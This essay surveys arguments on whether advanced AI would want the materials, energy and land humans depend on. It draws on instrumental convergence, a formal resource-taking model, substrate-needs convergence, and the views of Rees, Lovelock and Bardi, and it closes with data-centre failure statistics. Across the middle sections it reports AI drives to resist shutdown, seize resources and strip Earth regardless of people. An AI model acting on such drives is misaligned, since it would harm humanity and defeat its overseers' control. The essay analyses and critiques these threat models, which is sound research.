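# Would Advanced AI Want the Materials, Energy and Places That Humans Depend On?

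## What computers need and what people need

Advanced AI here means AI that can run and expand its own industry, from mines and power plants to chip factories. No such system exists yet, and people build, power and repair the hardware that today's systems run on. Whether advanced AI would want the materials, energy and places that humans depend on matters because much of the worry about AI concerns indifference rather than hatred. An AI that gave human lives no weight might still do people no harm if it had no use for these things, but if it did have a use for them, it could kill people without aiming to.

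### Two lists of needs

Spaceflight gives the clearest list of what a person needs, because spacecraft designers must supply everything that people normally get from Earth. NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)* (2023), a technical brief for those designers, gives amounts for these needs. *Best Practices Guide for Energy-Efficient Data Center Design* (Van Geet and Sickinger, 2024) describes what a data centre (a building full of servers) needs to keep running.

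| Need | A computer | A person | How the needs relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Steady electricity from any source | About 3,035 kcal of food a day | Overlap: power plants and crops can use the same land |
| Air | None for the computing itself; often clean air as a coolant | Oxygen at a partial pressure of 145–155 mmHg, within a total pressure of 34.5–103 kPa | Little overlap |
| Water | Optional, for cooling | At least 2.5 litres a day to drink | Overlap where data centres use fresh water |
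| Temperature | 18–27 °C recommended for air entering today's servers | 18–27 °C | Overlap, for now |
| Heat | A place to put nearly all the power it draws | Surroundings cool enough to carry off body heat | Conflict if machines heat the surroundings |
| Materials | Metals, silicon | Food from sunlit, watered land | Conflict where mining fouls soil and water |
| Upkeep | Spare parts and the industry that makes them | Living systems that renew air, water and food | Conflict where industry displaces living things |

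The server temperature range, which looks strikingly close to the human one, is an industry guideline rather than a physical limit. It comes from ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers, and the major manufacturers have accepted it, according to TechTarget's *Use ASHRAE guidelines to get server temperature right*. The conventional wisdom used to be that data centres should be kept at 55 °F, about 13 °C. ASHRAE also allows one common class of equipment to run at up to 32 °C, though few if any data centres get so warm, as TechTarget's *Data center temperature and humidity guidelines* notes. Cost is part of the reason they stay cooler. Energy Star's *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use* works through a case in which an operator saves 10% of the cooling energy by letting the air warm up, but the building's total consumption rises by 8%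 because the server fans work harder and the computing equipment draws 20% more power.

Computers need a heat sink, which is somewhere to release their heat, whether air, water or empty space. Van Geet and Sickinger advise operators to avoid compressor-driven cooling where they can, and to send as much heat as possible to dry coolers, which pass it to the air without using up water. Fresh water is a convenience for a data centre, whereas a person can't survive more than a few days without it.

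The energy needs of computers and people differ mostly in amount. NASA's food allowance works out to about 150 watts of continuous power per person. A single rack of servers, at the 10 to 25 kilowatts that Van Geet and Sickinger use in their examples, draws the same power that 70 to 170 people get from food. But people have to get their energy from food, and nearly all food begins with plants growing in sunlight. A computer runs equally well on power from a solar farm, a reactor or a gas turbine, so it competes with crops only when its power supply occupies land that could grow them.

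Computers are made mostly of common metals. A standard server weighs about 15.8 kg, including 12.3 kg of iron and its alloys and 2.65 kg of other metals such as copper, according to *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks. Chips built for AI have a different mix. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on Portuguese language models, attributes to ten training runs a share of the material in the Nvidia processors they used, including 307 grams of copper and 3 grams of silicon. Most of that copper is in the metal block that draws heat off the chip, so the demand for materials comes partly from the need for cooling. Rarer materials are used in small amounts. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists gold, silver, palladium and tantalum in the circuit boards, and warns that a few countries dominate the supply of some materials needed to make chips.

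Computers also need replacement parts. *Tucano 2 Cool* assumes that a processor is used for three years, but that is an accounting assumption, and owners often replace working chips because better ones are available. Still, hardware does fail, so a machine meant to run for centuries needs a supply of new parts, which requires mines, refineries, chip plants and the power to run them. This is by far the largest of a computer's needs, and people currently provide all of it.

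The two sides conflict less over what each consumes than over what each can afford to ruin. A computer has no need of breathable air, soil or drinkable rivers, so an industry that served only computers would lose little by spoiling them. Copper mining already shows how this goes: the *Expert Assessment* records acid drainage from mines, and soil and water laced with heavy metals and radioactive material. People restrain such damage because they live downstream of it. Waste heat, the heat left over when energy has done its work, raises the same problem on a larger scale, since it has to leave the planet as infrared radiation and machines may tolerate a warmer planet than people can. (Some writers go further and argue that self-maintaining machines would come to reshape their surroundings to suit machine parts whatever their goals, a claim known as substrate-needs convergence.)

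### Why a machine would want matter

An AI's need for resources does not show that it would try to get them. No program wants copper for its own sake. The usual argument is that an AI would have an instrumental interest in resources, meaning it would want them because they help with another goal.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed the early form of the argument. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), published in a 2008 conference volume, describes "drives" that will appear in sufficiently advanced AI of any design, and defines them as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot that values nothing except playing chess. The robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't play chess when it is off, and a reason to get more computing power, because that would make it play better.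 The same holds for almost any goal. Omohundro lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy (energy that can still do work) and matter, and a drive to acquire them does not by itself include concern for whoever already owns them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its now-standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis, according to which some intermediate goals would raise the chance of success for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, counts resource acquisition among these goals and gives two reasons why a superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly every task) would not stop at a modest stock. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve nearly any purpose, including faster thinking, backups and defences. Acquiring more also keeps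 getting easier, because one self-copying space probe could in principle start the settlement of everything within reach. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the cosmos to build computers to plan the planet's future and walls to guard it. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that people might be threats and "certainly constitute physical resources".

*Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even an AI that cared only about digital things would want physical resources, because the digital realm exists only in physical machinery. The AI would want matter for more chips, energy to run them and some way to cool them. The page compares this with human mining. People didn't evolve to care about rock a hundred metres down, but they dig enormous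 pits in it because they want things made of metal. The argument seems right, but it doesn't establish how much matter a digital mind would use or whose matter it would use.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) identifies a small part of the argument that is strictly true. If an agent gains more plans to choose from, while its goal, its world and the value of its old plans stay the same, its best plan must be at least as good as before. This does not guarantee that acquiring resources helps in practice, because acquisition takes time, changes the world, and may provoke other people or machines to respond.

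Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, build a fuller model, and they aim it squarely at the idea that an indifferent AI would ignore people. Their universe consists of separate regions, one of which, call it *h*, holds the humans. The agent has a stock of resources, its actions in each region use up or yield resources, and it picks whichever strategy leads to the final state it values most. It is indifferent to *h* if nothing that happens there changes its score. Now suppose two things:

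- The agent can extract resources from *h* in a way that pays for itself, using only means that it has not committed elsewhere.
- Those resources make possible a plan for the other regions that scores higher than the best plan without them.

Then every optimal strategy takes resources from *h*. Let *u* be the best score available elsewhere without *h*'s resources, *U* the score with them, and Δ*u* the most that the state of *h* can matter to the agent. Even an agent that cares somewhat about people will take the resources if *U* > *u* + Δ*u*.

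In a toy version, each region is a row of ones and zeros, and the agent gains points for ones in the regions it cares about. Burning a digit yields a unit of energy, and flipping a zero to a one uses a unit. An agent that gives region *h* no weight burns all of *h*'s digits, or all but one, as long as enough zeros remain elsewhere to flip.

The theorem depends heavily on both suppositions. An AI whose every machine already has better work to do in orbit has no spare resources to use on *h*, at least for a while. An agent that already has all it wants gains nothing from more energy, so the theorem does not apply to it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also concede that the model describes a perfect, more or less omniscient maximiser, and that it may reveal little about what a bounded system would end up doing.

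### Modest goals

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the case for AI risk, points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that an AI might have goals that are easy to satisfy, or might care only about the near future. It might also not be a maximiser at all. Grace imagines a scale that runs from a thermostat to a machine that founds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 °F. Many useful systems could sit near the thermostat end. An AI could work hard to make Walmart profitable, with plans and forecasts, and never seize a power grid to do it, because its builders didn't give it that behaviour. Buyers would also have a reason to prefer such systems if maximisers tend to cause damage.

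On Yudkowsky and Soares's site, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* argues that an AI with many goals will never be fully satisfied if even one of them is open-ended. It compares this to people, who want only so much oxygen but never stop wanting to improve the world. Bostrom makes a similar case about an AI told to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep rechecking the count with ever more equipment, for ever smaller gains in certainty.

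Bostrom attaches an easily overlooked condition to this, that the agent gives up nothing it values to get the extra resources. If taking over a continent carries even a slight risk of failure, a thirty-third check on the paperclips may not be worth it. The stronger reply to Grace is about engineering. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, also on the site, argues that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable pattern for a planning system than pushing a little and then stopping. That is a conjecture about the kind of minds training produces, and it could be false. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* offers a more hopeful proposal, that developers simply give AIs the inexpensive things they appear to want, but it too grants that this stops working as a safeguard once AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity.

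The philosopher David Thorstad thinks there is a problem at an earlier step in the argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates three claims: that resources would help with many goals, that agents will pursue them, and that agents will pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help with most of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain of getting away with it, because other things matter too. Defenders of the thesis therefore need to show that AIs will lack such scruples or hold them too weakly. Thorstad adds that language models understand morality well, and reports that GPT-4o rejected a suggestion to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A chatbot's reply is weak evidence of what an AI would do if it had its own factories, but the logical point does not depend on it. In Benson-Tilsen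 and Soares's model, Thorstad's question is why anyone should expect Δ*u* to be small.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position, arguing that the thesis contains some truth but may be of little use for prediction, because one often cannot say which of an agent's options carries more power without knowing its goals. The thesis is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An AI that could run and expand its own industry might well be in that position, so the doubts about prediction are less reassuring for such an AI than for today's systems.

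### Three questions

People who argue about AI and Earth tend to treat three questions as one: whether Earth is useful to machines, whether it is the best place for them, and whether they would leave it alone if it were not.

Going by the lists of needs, Earth would almost certainly be useful to an advanced AI. It has metals, energy, air and water to absorb heat, and the only chip industry. It is much less clear that Earth is the best place, because little of the Sun's light falls on it and some electronics fare poorly in damp, oxygen-rich air. But a better place elsewhere would not by itself protect people. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI would not have to choose between Earth and space, just as humans with plenty of land of their own have kept clearing chimpanzee forest, mostly without malice. Benson-Tilsen and Soares grant that computers may be easier to cool in space and sunlight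 easier to collect there. They argue, however, that anyone who infers from this that Earth is safe must show that stripping it would use more resources than it yields. They put the yield at roughly 10 million joules of sunlight per square metre of land per day, plus a stock of some 100 million joules per square metre in living matter. An AI with a solar system to draw on might give up little by leaving people alone, but it would give up something, so it would need a reason to do it.

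Three answers recur in the literature. The first, held by the physicist Frank Tipler, is that powerful machines will leave, because resources are so abundant that machines will have no reason to compete with people. The second, held by Benson-Tilsen, Soares and Yudkowsky, is that machines will use Earth as well as everything else unless their goals give them a reason not to. The third is that people will remain worth keeping as partners or workers. J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser defend a version of this view in which trade and cooperation benefit even very capable machines.

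## Arguments that machines and people suit different surroundings

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, observes that people survive only in a narrow range of physical conditions, while machines can operate in a much wider one. Hardly anyone disputes this, but writers draw very different conclusions from it. The astronomer Martin Rees expects electronic minds to settle in deep space and leave Earth's people in peace. The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who has spent years explaining Landry's work, expect machines to make Earth uninhabitable. James Lovelock, who originated the Gaia hypothesis, expected machines to protect the living planet for a while and perhaps to end it later. Ugo Bardi expects people and machines to divide the territory.

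*ARCHES* itself is pessimistic. It considers "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that changes the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people can't stop. It compares an arbitrary AI of this kind to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly kill an unprotected human. But the comparison depends on the AI being arbitrary, and people would build it, on Earth. *ARCHES* allows that a research community deeply committed to preserving human life might build one that kept the planet survivable.

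### Leaving for space

Rees has argued several times that advanced AI would have reason to leave Earth. In Edge's 2015 essay collection *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, Rees calls Earth's biosphere "far from optimal" for advanced AI and says space would be the preferred place because robotic builders would have the most scope there. Rees gives fuller reasons in *The Future of Spaceflight*, a 2024 speech that became a museum article. Robots need far less upkeep than astronauts, and a journey of several years is little harder for them than a six-month trip to Mars. Rees adds that fully electronic minds would need no atmosphere and might prefer zero gravity, especially for building very large structures.

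*Deep Space Exploration Could Lead to Emergence of New Genetically Modified Humans* quotes an article Rees wrote for New Scientist. He argues that Earth would no longer attract such minds, so they would be "likely to leave our descendants undisturbed".

A machine that doesn't need air has one less reason to stay on Earth, but that gives it no reason to ignore the metal and sunlight here. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent takes resources from any region where it would gain more than it uses up, however good the other regions are. Rees's conclusion therefore needs a further assumption, either that machines would use up more in taking Earth's resources than they gained, or that they would not want very much.

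In the Scientific American article *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio argue that the evolution of electronic beings "will not involve natural selection", so such beings need not be aggressive or expansionist and might spend a billion years in quiet contemplation. But Rees and Livio also conclude that people will be unable to fathom these beings' motives. If so, nobody can predict that the beings will keep to themselves.

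In Rees's story, the electronic minds descend from human settlers on Mars, who redesign their children with genetic and cyborg technology, far from any regulator, until some of the descendants become fully electronic. Those minds start out in space, so they never have to leave Earth. Advanced AI would more likely start among the power plants and chip factories that people use now, and it would have to use them at least until it had built others. Rees also doesn't seem to rely on departure for safety, since the 2024 article says that human survival will depend on AI remaining "benevolent".

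### Remaking Earth

Landry reaches the opposite conclusion. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that a planner would want resources, whereas Landry's claim, substrate-needs convergence, is that machines' parts would change their surroundings to suit their substrate (the physical stuff they are made of and run on) without any plan to do so. Ellen explains the mechanism in *The convergent dynamic we missed*. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, breaks the argument into eight premises and a conclusion.

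A hypothetical case illustrates the proposed process. Suppose a network of automated factories uses many slightly different ventilation units, and one design leaves the air around a plant a little drier. Nobody chose this effect and no instrument records it. Metal near that plant corrodes more slowly, so the plant produces more, including more ventilation units of the same design, and other plants copy it. After enough rounds the whole region is dry, though no part of the system had that goal. Ellen deliberately refers to needs rather than motives. Similarly, the hair-like growths on small dinosaurs' front legs evolved into feathers without the dinosaurs planning it.

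The steps differ a good deal in how well their defenders support them.

| Step | Support | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Parts wear out, so a lasting system must make replacements and run the mines, chemical plants and factories behind them | Ordinary engineering | Sound |
| Parts vary, through new code, altered hardware and new connections | Follows if the system learns and repairs itself | Sound |
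| Parts have side effects that the system can't fully foresee | Limits of sensors, models and machinery | Sound |
| Parts whose side effects favour more such parts become more common | Natural selection | Holds if the variations pass to later copies |
| No system can correct these effects well enough to keep its original goals | Analogies | Assumed |
| The surroundings drift outside human limits | Contrasts between machine and living chemistry | Partly argued, with mistakes |

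Landry estimates that this selection would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. Life took about 3.7 billion years to produce a species that could begin a mass extinction, so Ellen gives four reasons why machines would be so much faster. They would start with working code and infrastructure instead of from scratch. Standard hardware lets them copy code without physically rebuilding anything. They could make new components in days to months, while people take decades to grow up. And Earth's current conditions are further from what machines need than from what living things need.

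The first three reasons suggest that machines would change faster than animals, but they don't support a figure of 500 years over 50 or 50,000, and Ellen shows no calculation. The fourth is an odd reason to expect speed, because a bigger gap should take longer to close, unless it also makes the pressure to close it much stronger. That period would start only once machines could sustain themselves. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra thought this more likely than not to happen within ten years.

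### Problems with the chemistry

Ellen's main illustration is temperature. Making chips takes extreme heat and computing works best in extreme cold, while a human body has to stay near room temperature all its life. According to Ellen, silicon dioxide has to pass 1,400 °C before an ingot melts. But that figure belongs to the element silicon, which melts at about 1,414 °C. Silicon dioxide, or silica, the main ingredient of sand and glass, melts roughly 300 degrees higher. (Ellen also writes its formula as SO₂, which is sulphur dioxide, a gas.)

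These slips matter less than the mistaken inference from a need for hot furnaces to a need for a hot planet. The heat that melts silicon stays inside a furnace, and people work comfortably in the same building. The example of cold doesn't support the inference either, since today's servers run in air that suits people, and an AI that wanted colder chips could refrigerate just the chips.

In *On the Possibility of Impossibility of AGI Long Term Safety*, a layman's summary of Landry's work, Yen claims more broadly that carbon reactions generally happen between −100 and 500 °C and silica reactions between 500 and 3,000 °C. Both ranges have large exceptions. Microscopic algae called diatoms build silica shells in cold seawater, and carbon removes oxygen from iron ore in blast furnaces at well over 1,000 °C.

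Yen's argument about rust is stronger. Living things need oxygen and water, but both corrode the metal in machines. How strongly an AI would prefer dry, oxygen-poor air for its machines depends on measured failure rates. Yen also considers chips made of carbon nanotubes and grants that they would lower the risk of poisoning people, but argues that the machines would still compete with people for atoms. That last point doesn't depend on any particular chemistry. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* likewise cites the damage that expanding industry already does to nature, which is much better evidence for the final step of the argument than any material's melting point. The damage shows that industry can ruin its surroundings unintentionally, but not that it is unable to stop.

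### Could a system hold its own parts in check?

Critics and defenders agree that the argument depends on its fifth step, the claim that no system could have enough control. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* acknowledges that proving this claim is beyond its scope. A reader who asked for a link to the proof received a long reply asking for patience.

The summary compares two physical systems. The pressure of a gas is easy to predict because the chaotic motions of its atoms average out, but the paths of three bodies orbiting one another are hard to predict because even the smallest measurement error grows exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies, even a superintelligence can't foresee what its actions will do.

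That seems right about forecasting, but control is a different task. The James Webb Space Telescope's orbit is unstable, so nobody could calculate its path years ahead and then leave it alone. Its operators measure the drift and correct it with small engine burns every few weeks. A critic in the comments similarly argues that people run complicated systems at very low failure rates by staying well inside their limits and keeping backups, so that small errors cancel instead of piling up. A defender of the argument replied that a Boeing plane lost a door panel in flight even after two crashes had brought the company closer scrutiny. Nobody denies that failures happen, but Landry's argument depends on failures accumulating in one direction, and a single lost door panel isn't evidence that they do.

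Ellen gives a better answer, which is that a system can monitor temperature and pressure but will miss countless subtler conditions. Error correction could even make matters worse by removing the harmful variants it can detect, which leaves those it can't detect with less competition. Her example from nature is the parasite toxoplasma, which harms rats even though they are vastly more capable. It stops them from fearing the smell of cats, which then eat the rats and carry the parasite onward.

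Still, whatever kills people has to reach them somehow, through the air, the water, the food supply, heat, poison or the loss of land. An AI that wanted people alive could monitor the things they need and act when those began to change, without tracking every side effect of every part. Yen considers a very similar objection, that the system would have to keep only a limited number of measurements in range, and answers mainly that people would have nothing to trade, so the machines would have no reason to do it. That answer depends on what the machines want, whereas the argument was supposed to work whatever they wanted.

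Yen also draws on Rice's theorem, a result in computing theory which shows that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, such as being safe. But a cautious system doesn't need to judge every possible program, because it can decline to run those it can't verify. Yen accepts that some programs can be checked, but says nobody could restrict an AI to those if it were fully free to rewrite itself. That may be true, but the AI might choose to restrict itself, and the theorem has no bearing on whether it would.

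A commenter named Linda objected that Landry's case merely restates the familiar alignment problem that an AI won't care about people unless someone makes it care. A reply in Landry's defence held that caring depends on metabolism, and that agents' interests will converge if they draw energy and materials from the world in the same way and diverge if they don't. The reply calls this a general theory but gives no evidence for it.

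#### Error-checked copies

Under Ellen's post, another commenter proposes that an AI keep a large population of copies that constantly check one another's software and shut down any corrupted copy. The commenter argues that, with enough checking, selection would take exponentially long to make even one wrong bit persist. Ellen replies that catching a flipped bit is simple, but catching a hallucination in a neural network or a bad interaction across an automated economy is a very different problem.

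Ellen is right that a checksum (a short code used to detect whether a file has changed) can't show whether a factory design has bad side effects. But exact copying weakens an earlier step in the argument, because selection requires changes that pass to later copies. If every part comes from a verified blueprint, accidental changes mostly disappear when the part is replaced, and the changes that last are those the system adopted through learning or redesign. Drift could still enter through those adopted changes. In the invented case, the plants copied the ventilation unit because it raised output, and nobody checked what it did to the air, though an AI that cared about people would have a reason to check.

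#### Sacred cows

Mitchell Porter, who debated the argument with Ellen online, suggested that a machine civilisation might have a culture of leaving living things alone. He argued that a culture can resist a lasting temptation, and gave the example of India, where the Hindu majority has refused to eat cows for thousands of years even though doing so would benefit a hungry population. A single AI might also have something like a toilet-trained child's instinct against polluting.

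Ellen answered that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is short in evolutionary terms; that cows and people need almost the same surroundings and benefit from each other; and that some people in India do slaughter cattle. Among machines, nearly all would have to show restraint, because any group that didn't could keep growing.

Sacred cows are a weaker example than they seem, because people may also have economic reasons to keep them. A family without enough land to feed a cow can still keep one by letting it graze on other people's land. But Ellen's last answer assumes that a small breach must grow into a total one, and India has kept a vast herd of cattle despite the slaughter. Yen makes the same assumption, imagining a barrier between the machine world and the living one in which even a momentary pinhole would be fatal. A pinhole would be fatal only if whatever got through multiplied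 faster than anyone could remove it. People have cleared invading rats from entire islands, including South Georgia, well after the rats had spread.

Porter concluded that the argument might show that safe AI is unachievable in practice, but not that it is logically impossible. Ellen replied that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That is fair, but it is a much weaker claim than Landry's.

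### Would all of the machines leave?

Porter and the commenter on Ellen's post both suggested that machines could operate away from people. The commenter imagined an AI that cared about people and put nearly all its infrastructure on uninhabited planets and moons, guarding the inhabited ones from a distance. Ellen objected that this assumes the AI would go on caring. It does, but anyone testing the claim that an AI that goes on caring would fail has to assume the same thing.

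Ellen's reply to Porter is stronger, and it applies equally to Rees. She compares asking why the machines wouldn't all go to space to asking why an invasive species in Australia doesn't decide to move to another island, since a population doesn't make decisions. Leaving uses resources, so groups that stay and spend those resources on growth will outnumber the groups that leave. Even if most machines went, a few decades of activity by the rest could be enough to end human civilisation.

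This part of the argument does not depend on the claim that control is impossible. It requires only several independent machine groups, open resources on Earth, and nobody to enforce restraint. Rees and Livio avoid it by asserting, without giving a reason, that natural selection will have stopped. The reply is much weaker if there is a single AI, or a group of AIs that could make and keep an agreement, since those that left could also police those that stayed. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* says that the theory also covers a single AI, because it treats even one AI as a population of parts. But that again depends on the fifth step, for which there is no proof.

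### Machines that need a living planet

People have a reason not to ruin the surroundings they depend on. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argues that machines would have no such check, but Lovelock thought they would have one. The Gaia hypothesis, which Lovelock developed with the biologist Lynn Margulis, holds that living things have adjusted the air, land and oceans over billions of years in ways that keep Earth habitable, even as the Sun has grown brighter. Lovelock (2020), in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an article adapted from the book *Novacene*, applies this to "cyborgs", self-sufficient electronic beings that design and build themselves. Lovelock argues that, at least initially, they will need people "and the whole organic world" to keep the planet cool, so the two sides won't go to war.

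Powell's *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* reports the claim that neither people nor cyborgs could tolerate temperatures above about 50 °C. That limit is too low for electronics. Manufacturers sell chips for use near car engines that are rated up to about 125 °C. Machines would still have reasons to avoid a much hotter planet, because cooling becomes harder as the surroundings warm up, but they could tolerate higher temperatures than people can.

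A bigger difficulty is that Lovelock also describes a way for the machines to cool the Earth themselves. Powell reports his suggestion that cyborgs might cover large areas of it with mirrors to reflect sunlight. If this worked, the machines would still need a cool planet but would not need living things to cool it. They would also have plenty of time to build the mirrors, since the Sun brightens by only about 1% in a hundred million years. Lovelock therefore has to assume that regulating the climate with forests and plankton would continue to take fewer resources than using anything a machine could build.

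Even if an AI valued the biosphere as a cooling system, that would not do much to protect people. The organisms that draw carbon dioxide out of the air are mostly plants and plankton, and humans have lately been warming the planet, so the AI could preserve those organisms without preserving humans.

Lovelock seems to have accepted that the peace would be temporary. In the later stages that Powell describes, cyborgs with no need for oxygen or water might replace plants with silicon equivalents, including trees that bear batteries instead of fruit. Oxygen levels would fall, the blue sky would turn brown, and "organic Gaia will probably die". Landry reaches the same outcome through unplanned side effects, whereas Lovelock's cyborgs redesign the planet because they prefer it that way. In the meantime, Lovelock thought, they might keep people on display, like the plants that Londoners visit at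 Kew Gardens. They would need some curiosity or affection to do that, and needing a cool planet wouldn't give them either.

### Dividing the territory

Landry's defender claimed that a shared metabolism brings shared interests, but the competitive exclusion principle in ecology suggests that shared needs bring competition. The principle holds that two species can't coexist indefinitely if the same resource limits both. It generalises the result of an experiment in 1934, when the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in one flask with one food supply, and one of them died out. On this view, the danger comes from having the same needs, so a machine that wants nothing people want would be safe.

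Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, applies the principle to AI. Machines would want sunlit land for solar panels, and people need it for farms. In the extreme case, machines cover the whole planet with panels and nothing living survives. But Bardi thinks a division of the land is more likely, and compares it to the treeline on a mountain. Trees usually outcompete grass by shading it, but above a certain altitude, cold interferes with how trees move nutrients between roots and leaves, so grass grows there without competition from trees.

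Because the minerals for solar panels and computers are limited, AI would put them where sunlight is strongest. On Earth, panels do best in flat, dry, bright places such as the Sahara, the Atacama and central Australia, where few people have ever lived. They do badly above about 60° of latitude, in monsoon belts and under persistent sea cloud. In wet tropical forests, clouds cut their output by 40 to 60%. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40% of Earth's ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people. By his figures, space gets at least seven times the sunlight of good desert sites, so most of the machines would end up there.

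This forecast considers cost more than the other three do, and it depends on cost completely. Trees can't grow above the treeline, but solar panels still work in cloudy places, as Bardi acknowledges, and people have already installed large numbers of them in Britain. So the boundary between machines and people would move as prices changed. While deserts and orbits had room, a new panel would earn more there than in a rainy river delta. If the good sites filled up, or getting into orbit stayed expensive, the next best places would be the ones where people live. A shortage of minerals would favour putting panels in the sunniest sites, but it would also make every remaining ore deposit more attractive, including those under farms and forests.

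Chimpanzees show that the ecological principle leaves the question largely open. Bardi cites them as a species that survived beside humans because humans do not want to live in trees. Yen cites them as a species that humans outcompeted for resources despite being closely related. Both descriptions are accurate, because chimpanzees still live in African forests but have only a small foothold there.

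Bardi also grants that competitive exclusion doesn't determine how two species treat each other once they live apart. They might talk, ignore each other, or forget that the other exists. Bardi draws on Ursula Le Guin's novels, Shakespeare, the Koran and the belief that a superior intelligence must be merciful to support the hope that machines will be kind, but labels this section highly speculative. In Bardi's less gentle practical forecast, machines mine whatever ores people have left in the ground, and a smaller human population lives in the temperate and polar regions, getting its metal from the ruins of the previous civilisation.

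## How well computers last in breathable air

Yen's claim about rust is easier to check than most claims about what machines would want, because companies that run data centres count hardware failures. Breathable air shortens the life of electronics, mainly because it carries moisture. But the losses are small enough that operators often accept them to save money on cooling.

### How air and heat damage hardware

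Moisture does most of its harm through films of water too thin to see. On a circuit board, the film dissolves traces of salt or other dirt and lets the copper corrode. Where two neighbouring conductors are at different voltages, metal can also dissolve from one and form a tiny branching thread between them, causing a short circuit if it connects them. How much water settles on the board depends on relative humidity, the amount of vapour in the air as a percentage of the most it could hold at that temperature. Warming air without adding water lowers its relative humidity, which makes it less corrosive in this respect.

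Oxygen corrodes copper and steel much faster when water is present. Oxygen does less damage to the chip itself, because silicon reacts with it to form a thin layer of silicon dioxide that largely stops the reaction, and manufacturers also cover finished circuits with protective layers. The vulnerable parts are the connectors, solder and bare metal around the chip. Sulphur gases from traffic and industry also corrode copper and silver.

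Dust clogs fans and filters and coats components, which makes the components run hotter. Some dust contains salts that draw water from the air, which lets corrosion start at a lower humidity. Very dry air is also a problem because static electricity builds up more easily in it, though much of the static comes from people walking about. But the atmosphere protects electronics by blocking most of the radiation that damages them in space.

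Heat speeds up corrosion and also wears out the inside of a chip, where the current gradually pushes metal atoms along the wiring until a gap opens. Engineers often estimate the effect of heat with the Arrhenius acceleration factor, which gives the number by which a temperature rise multiplies the failure rate:

AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/Tb − 1/Te)]

Tb is the normal temperature and Te the higher one, both in kelvins. Ea is the activation energy, the energy barrier to the damaging process, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. Suppose Ea is 0.5 electronvolts and a part warms from 25 to 35 °C (298.15 to 308.15 kelvins). Then Ea/k is about 5,800, 1/Tb − 1/Te is about 0.000109, and their product is 0.63. The exponential of 0.63 is about 1.9, so a 2% yearly failure rate would rise to 3.8%.

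The formula uses the temperature of the part, which is usually hotter than the room. For a chip that warms from 75 to 85 °C, the same activation energy raises the failure rate by a factor of only 1.6. Failures in working data centres depend much less on temperature than the formula predicts. The formula alone would seem to give machines a good reason to want a cold planet, since it predicts that cooling a part from 25 to 5 °C would cut its failures to about a quarter.

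### A million disks

The best field evidence comes from *Environmental Conditions and Disk Reliability in Free-Cooled Datacenters* (Manousakis, Sankar and colleagues, 2016), which followed 1.07 million hard disks in nine Microsoft data centres for between 18 months and four years. Some of the data centres used free cooling, which here means fans blowing filtered outside air straight past the servers. A data centre counted as hot if at least a tenth of its readings over a year were above 24 °C, and as humid if at least a tenth were above 60% relative humidity. People would find many of these hot or humid conditions comfortable.

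| Conditions inside | Cooling | Disks | Disks failing per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool and dry | Chillers | 117,000 | 1.5% |
| Cool and dry | Cooling towers, with chillers when needed | 146,000 | 2.1% |
| Cool and dry | Outside air | 24,000 | 1.8% |
| Hot and dry | Chillers | 16,000 | 2.0% |
| Hot and dry | Cooling towers, with chillers when needed | 100,000 | 2.3% |
| Hot and humid | Outside air (four data centres) | 666,000 | 3.1%, 5.1%, 5.1% and 5.4% |

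Heat without humidity made little difference, and cold, dry outside air made little difference either. The four humid data centres had two to nearly four times the failure rate of the best one. But all four were also hot and used outside air, and none of the nine data centres was cool and humid, so the table isn't enough to show that humidity by itself caused the extra failures.

The types of failure point to moisture more directly. A disk's moving parts sit in a sealed case, but its controller board and connector are exposed. In a hot, dry data centre, faults in the controller or connection made up 33% of failures in the most common disk model. In one of the humid data centres they made up 66%, and technicians found corrosion on the failed disks. For three months in the summer of 2013, disks there failed at four to five times the earlier daily rate. The disks had shown no such jump the summer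 before, which suggests that the corrosion had been building up. Some of the moisture came from the cooling system, which sprayed water into hot, dry air to cool it.

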